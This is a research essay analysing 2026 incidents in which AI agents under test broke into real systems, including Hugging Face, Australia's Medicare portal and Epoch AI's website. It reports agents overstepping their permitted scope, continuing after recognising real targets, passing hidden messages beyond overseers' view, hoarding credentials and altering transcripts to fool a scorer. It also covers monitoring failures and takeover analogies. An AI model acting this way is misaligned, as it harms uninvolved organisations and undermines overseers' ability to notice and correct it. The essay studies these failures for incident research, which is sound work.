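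OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. According to its technical report, agents had been leaving one another messages since May. An alert led staff to this activity on 27 June, but OpenAI's on-call responders advised that the test could continue. The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the company discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

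OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor, Irregular, had left them connected. One model carried on after recognising that its target was real, another persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and a third stopped when it realised that it was not in one.

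Meta and Google have reported incidents too. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which came out before Google's report, says that all the disclosures after Anthropic's concerned the same underlying issue. Irregular had invented a company for a test without noticing that a real website had the same name, and models from several of its customers attacked the real site. Meta's case should therefore probably be grouped with one of Anthropic's.

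In June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on health got into a non-public statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI learned of this only in August and found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The government found out later still, through a general mailbox, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, which cites the BBC. At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's strategy chief apologised and said staff had treated the intrusion as a technical matter. After a rapid official review, the prime minister promised mandatory reporting of AI breaches and a regulator that can impose penalties.

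Outsiders have found further cases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. According to SiliconANGLE, a moderator had noticed the messages in June and begun deleting them, and the agents made backup pages. The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute says that during one of the institute's own routine tests, with open internet access and some safety filters off, agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

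The latest case, from October, is less well documented. A Russian blog post, AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), relays a report that the research company Trajectory Labs gave Google's Gemini agents the impossible task of obtaining the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and told them never to give up. About 40 agents probed the real website of Epoch AI, the organisation that runs the benchmark, and looked for other routes when it blocked them. Epoch could not confirm which model was involved.

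### Rules for including and coding cases

Valeriano and Maness's dataset of cyber operations offers a model, since they had to decide what counted as one incident. For AI agents, a coder might include an event if:

1. an agent, and not a person, chose the harmful step;
2. the people responsible for the agent had not meant to allow that step, even if their instructions did not rule it out;
3. the step affected a real person, or a real system that the agent had no permission to use;
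4. the developer, the victim or a named investigator has confirmed the main facts.

The first rule excludes ordinary crime. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainalysis Warns Customers After "Offensive Agentic" Security Incident* describes a break-in at a company that analyses cryptocurrency payments, in which an outside attacker used AI agents as tools. The fourth rule excludes, for now, the incident reported in IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026). The agent reportedly sent passwords to an outside website, but Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit. Even if they are true, a hidden instruction from an attacker could have caused the leak, in which case the first rule would also exclude it.

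The second rule will cause the most argument. Anthropic's models were instructed to break into a target and believed that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. The company says it saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal. The incidents still qualify as loss of control because nobody at Anthropic meant Claude to attack real companies. Coders should record the agent's false belief separately, however, because a model that misunderstands its situation may need different remedies from one that understands it and continues anyway.

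| Incident | Developer | Test or deployment | Instruction | Harm | Who noticed first | Did anyone stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | Internal test | Solve hacking exercises | Servers compromised, limited private data taken | Hugging Face | Yes, a week after the main intrusion |
| Company with the same name as a fictional one | Anthropic and others | Contractor's test | Break into a fictional company | Credentials taken, database opened | Anthropic, in a later review | Not during Anthropic's runs |
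| Malicious software package | Anthropic | Contractor's test | Find hidden data in a simulation | 15 systems ran it, one company's credentials taken | The public software registry | The registry removed it after about an hour |
| Unrelated company's application | Anthropic | Contractor's test | Find hidden data in a simulation | Application compromised | Anthropic, in a later review | The model stopped itself |
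| Medicare portal | OpenAI | Unclear | Research health spending | Non-public statistics reached | OpenAI, about two months later | Unclear |
| German wiki | Probably OpenAI | Test | Complete a timed test | Site filled with messages and tampered with | A moderator | Deletion did not stop it at first |
| Epoch AI's website | Google, according to the testers | Outside experiment | Find answers that did not exist | Attempted intrusion | Epoch AI | The first block did not |

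The developer does not appear to have been the first to notice an intrusion while it was going on in any of the seven rows. A reviewer would probably find that pattern more interesting than the number of incidents. The pattern may partly reflect selection, though, because a company that stops an agent within minutes may never tell anybody.

Coders will also disagree about causes. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, attributes the intrusions to a model malfunction caused by badly configured tests. Anthropic considers them closer to an operational failure than to a model failure. A dataset of incidents would therefore need at least two coders per incident, as William & Mary's project has for each article.

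### Did anyone lose control?

The Hugging Face intrusion clearly meets the first half of the definition. Whether it meets the second half depends on what "readily" means. The agents were on the internet from 8 July, and OpenAI did not begin to contain them until 20 July. For those 12 days the company could not correct the agents because it had not understood what they were doing, but it stopped them quickly once it understood.

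Some details look more like resistance to correction. OpenAI rebuilt the compromised service in early July, which wiped the agents' messages, but by 8 July agents had found a new way to communicate. METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. But those agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and neither OpenAI nor METR describes an agent fighting off a shutdown.

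OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that more capable models might make real loss of control possible. That seems about right, since there is now a precedent for a temporary loss of control that the developer failed to notice, but not for one that people tried and failed to end.

### Who reports the incidents, and how independent they are

Most of what is known about these incidents comes from the companies whose systems caused them. OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a law on reporting, and acknowledged that notification was currently at their discretion. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra over how the news arrived.

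Outside investigation helps, but the company decides how much investigators can examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. METR says the period began on 26 June, though nearly all the transcripts it reviewed date from 7 July or later. Both periods exclude the first warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) had to rely on OpenAI's own report for the signs that the company missed.

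OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond the general terms of the investigation. METR took no fee and says that, except where noted, the redactions did not affect its conclusions. But it admits that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions. A reader of the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong objected that a truly independent inquiry would have the access and editorial freedom of the American board that investigates air crashes. Historians are used to sources with something to hide, but they can usually compare one government's archive with another's, whereas here only OpenAI has the full record.

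The seven rows also represent fewer than seven independent cases. Three involve the same contractor and the same mistaken belief about internet access. At least two involve OpenAI, and the wiki case probably does too. In the Hugging Face case, the 700 attackers exchanged advice and assigned one another work, so counting them as 700 separate decisions would greatly overstate the evidence.

IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) describes a larger collection, a ledger by the company Manifold Security of 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. Only 24 per cent of the reports fully explained the root cause, and 12 per cent named the exact model and version. A scholar who wanted to compare models would therefore have about seven usable cases.

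The median delay between an incident and its disclosure was 70 days. If that holds, about half of the incidents from late August were still undisclosed on 30 October, when the ledger listed 59 incidents, so an apparent fall in recent months would be very weak evidence of a real one. The true median delay is probably longer, because the 70-day figure excludes incidents that nobody has disclosed yet.

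### What a rate would require

Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, went wrong. Irregular reports incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. These figures are more informative than most people had expected, because a list of incidents normally omits the number of runs in which nothing happened.

They are still not the rate a reviewer would want. A model on a properly sealed machine cannot easily attack a stranger, so by Mahoney and Goertz's principle most sealed runs do not belong in the count. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude "could have obtained" internet access, which may be many more than the runs in which the connection was open. The review may also have missed some incidents. A better formula would be:

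rate = incidents found ÷ (share of incidents the review detects × runs in which an incident was possible)

If 10,000 of the runs had an open connection and the review caught half of the incidents, the rate would be 6 ÷ (0.5 × 10,000), or about one in 830, which is 28 times the first figure. Both assumptions are invented, but Anthropic could replace them with real numbers. It could count the open connections in its logs and estimate the detection rate by planting fake incidents among the transcripts and seeing how many its reviewers found.

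A rate per hour of activity might compare models more fairly than a rate per run, because a run may last minutes or days and Irregular says that incidents usually came after hundreds of steps. The rate for one kind of test would also be weak evidence about other uses. Anthropic told the Australian hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of records for intrusions into Australian government sites and found none, but most of those records were probably ordinary conversations.

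None of the recorded runs led to a loss of control that nobody could reverse. The rule of three therefore gives an upper bound of about one in 47,000 runs. At 100 million runs a year, that bound would still allow more than 2,000 irreversible escapes annually. If today's agents are not capable of surviving a determined effort to shut them down, these runs do not count as negative cases, because an irreversible escape was not possible in any of them.

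The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. A log would give researchers the cases they lack, though they would still need a count of uneventful runs.

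### Near misses with nuclear weapons

Security scholars have argued before about how to interpret accidents that stopped short of catastrophe. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) compares two competing theories of organisations. High reliability theory holds that organisations can run dangerous technology with almost no accidents if they put safety first, duplicate their safeguards and learn from mistakes. Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that small failures in complex, fast-moving systems will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw.

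The absence of an accidental nuclear war seemed to favour the first theory. Sagan therefore looked for the hidden close calls that the second theory implies, and found many in the American records. One night during the Cuban crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and raised the alarm for sabotage. The wrong alarm sounded at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots headed for the runway in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons before an officer stopped them.

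Sagan concluded that the close calls fitted Perrow's theory better. He also showed that safeguards can cause accidents, because every extra device or alarm can itself fail in an unexpected way. In a small example from Anthropic's second incident, one of the 15 systems that ran the malicious package belonged to a security company that had installed it to check it for malware.

Others read the same record more optimistically. Bruno Tertrais, in *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017), attributed the absence of nuclear use to human prudence and effective safeguards. In November 1979, data from an exercise appeared on American warning screens as a Soviet attack. Officers checked other sensors, saw no attack, and stood down. On his view, a false alarm that ends this way is evidence that the system works.

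Counting the near misses cannot settle the dispute. Suppose there were 20 serious false alarms in 81 years. The upper bound on the chance that an alarm leads to war is then 13.9 per cent, which gives an annual bound of 3.4 per cent. If historians discover another 20, the bound per alarm falls to 7.2 per cent, but alarms are twice as frequent, so the annual bound is 3.6 per cent. The new alarms show both that things go wrong more often and that the safeguards held more often, and the two effects almost cancel out.

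A better approach is to ask, as Sagan did, what ended each episode. An episode gives the optimists some support if a safeguard caught the error as its designers intended, and counts somewhat against them if it ended by luck. METR found that the Hugging Face attack wound down after many agents' runs terminated on 12 July, but it doesn't know why so many ended then. This was a week before OpenAI's alarm, so OpenAI's safeguards can't be credited with ending the main attack.

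OpenAI replies that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This counterfactual has evidence behind it, because the company can run the monitor on the old transcripts. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, and a monitor may do worse on an incident its designers haven't seen. The June alert raises another doubt, because people looked into it but let the test continue.

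Sagan's book is encouraging for authors who want to write about AI incidents, because a leading academic press published a study of a catastrophe that had never happened, based on detailed evidence about events that might have led to it. But Sagan had declassified records from the institution he was studying, and he stated the rival theories clearly enough for the evidence to favour one of them.

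### A catalogue of precedents

The economist James Miller used much older evidence. His essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, which he wrote with extensive help from AI, lists thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong and pairs each with historical or natural cases of a similar pattern. People easily dismiss warnings about something that has never existed, so he wanted to show that these fears are extensions of familiar failures.

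*Precedents for the Unprecedented* is useful as a list of possibilities. Anyone who claims that a small group can never take over a much larger society has to account for Hernán Cortés. The paper is flawed as evidence of how likely a takeover is, because Miller chose cases in which the harm occurred. The *International Organization* editors' rules on case selection are meant to expose this fault. When a reader raised it, Miller agreed that the paper would have been stronger if it had included successful defences.

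Miller compares a takeover by superintelligence to the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru. He attributes the conquests to an advantage in planning and coordination, which a superintelligence would have to a much greater degree. But he also mentions other causes. Cortés had many thousands of local allies, and Francisco Pizarro arrived in Peru during a civil war, among people already weakened by disease. Spaniards without such help often failed. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived, and the Mapuche of southern Chile kept their independence for centuries.

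The pairing therefore supports the narrower claim that a small, well-organised force can take over a divided society if it finds allies. This is somewhat relevant to AI because the Hugging Face agents recruited one another, and a system might persuade people to help it. But the Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Aztecs or the Incas, so their victories provide little evidence about what superior intelligence can achieve by itself.

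The second pairing concerns the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to acquire power, because power helps with most things. Miller compares this with government agencies that outgrow their original task. His example is the US Department of Homeland Security, which he says was created to coordinate counterterrorism and quickly accumulated authority over immigration, transport security and disaster response. But Congress built the department in 2002 out of 22 existing agencies, which already did most of these jobs. A researcher who traced the process would find that, at least at the start, legislators gave the department these powers, not that it had learned to seek them.

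Other agencies may fit better, but the pairing would still need evidence that officials sought power because it served their mission, rather than for their own pay and status, which an AI system may not care about. The incidents of 2026 offer more direct evidence. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own exercises and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. It also found that the training of a model that contributed to the one responsible had rewarded attempts to probe beyond the permitted environment, and that these attempts grew more common during that training. Researchers can trace that mechanism in the system itself, without relying on analogies to Mexico or Washington.

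### Hypotheses for the next study

The most promising hypothesis is that impossible tasks make agents break rules. Exercises that no OpenAI model had solved made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Unsolved exercises also differ in other ways, since agents probably work on them for longer. A researcher could test the hypothesis by assigning solvable and broken tasks at random in a properly sealed environment and giving half of the agents an approved way to give up. Trajectory Labs' experiment had no such comparison, so it cannot show whether the impossible task or the order never to stop caused the trouble.

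Outsiders could also check OpenAI's claim that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the public product's instructions and software. Anthropic's suggestion that newer models stop more readily needs a fairer test, because each of its three models faced a different situation. If Australia's law passes, researchers should be able to compare reporting before and after it. OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about a later intrusion within 48 hours, compared with Manifold's median of 70 days.

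The Medicare case may be the most interesting for IR scholars because a foreign company's agent entered a government's system. Australia responded with hearings and a plan for regulation, and did not treat the intrusion as an attack by the United States. Researchers could survey officials now on whether a government would be as calm if the agent came from a company in a rival country, and a future incident may test their answers. The question is especially relevant because Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experts thought retaliation was more deserved when an accident involved AI.

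No study of these incidents could show how a system much more capable than its overseers would respond to an attempt to shut it down. The agents of 2026 misjudged how the scorer worked and got in one another's way, and such a system might not make these mistakes. The incidents also do not provide evidence about whether a lead in AI would be decisive or whether a rival would attack to prevent one.
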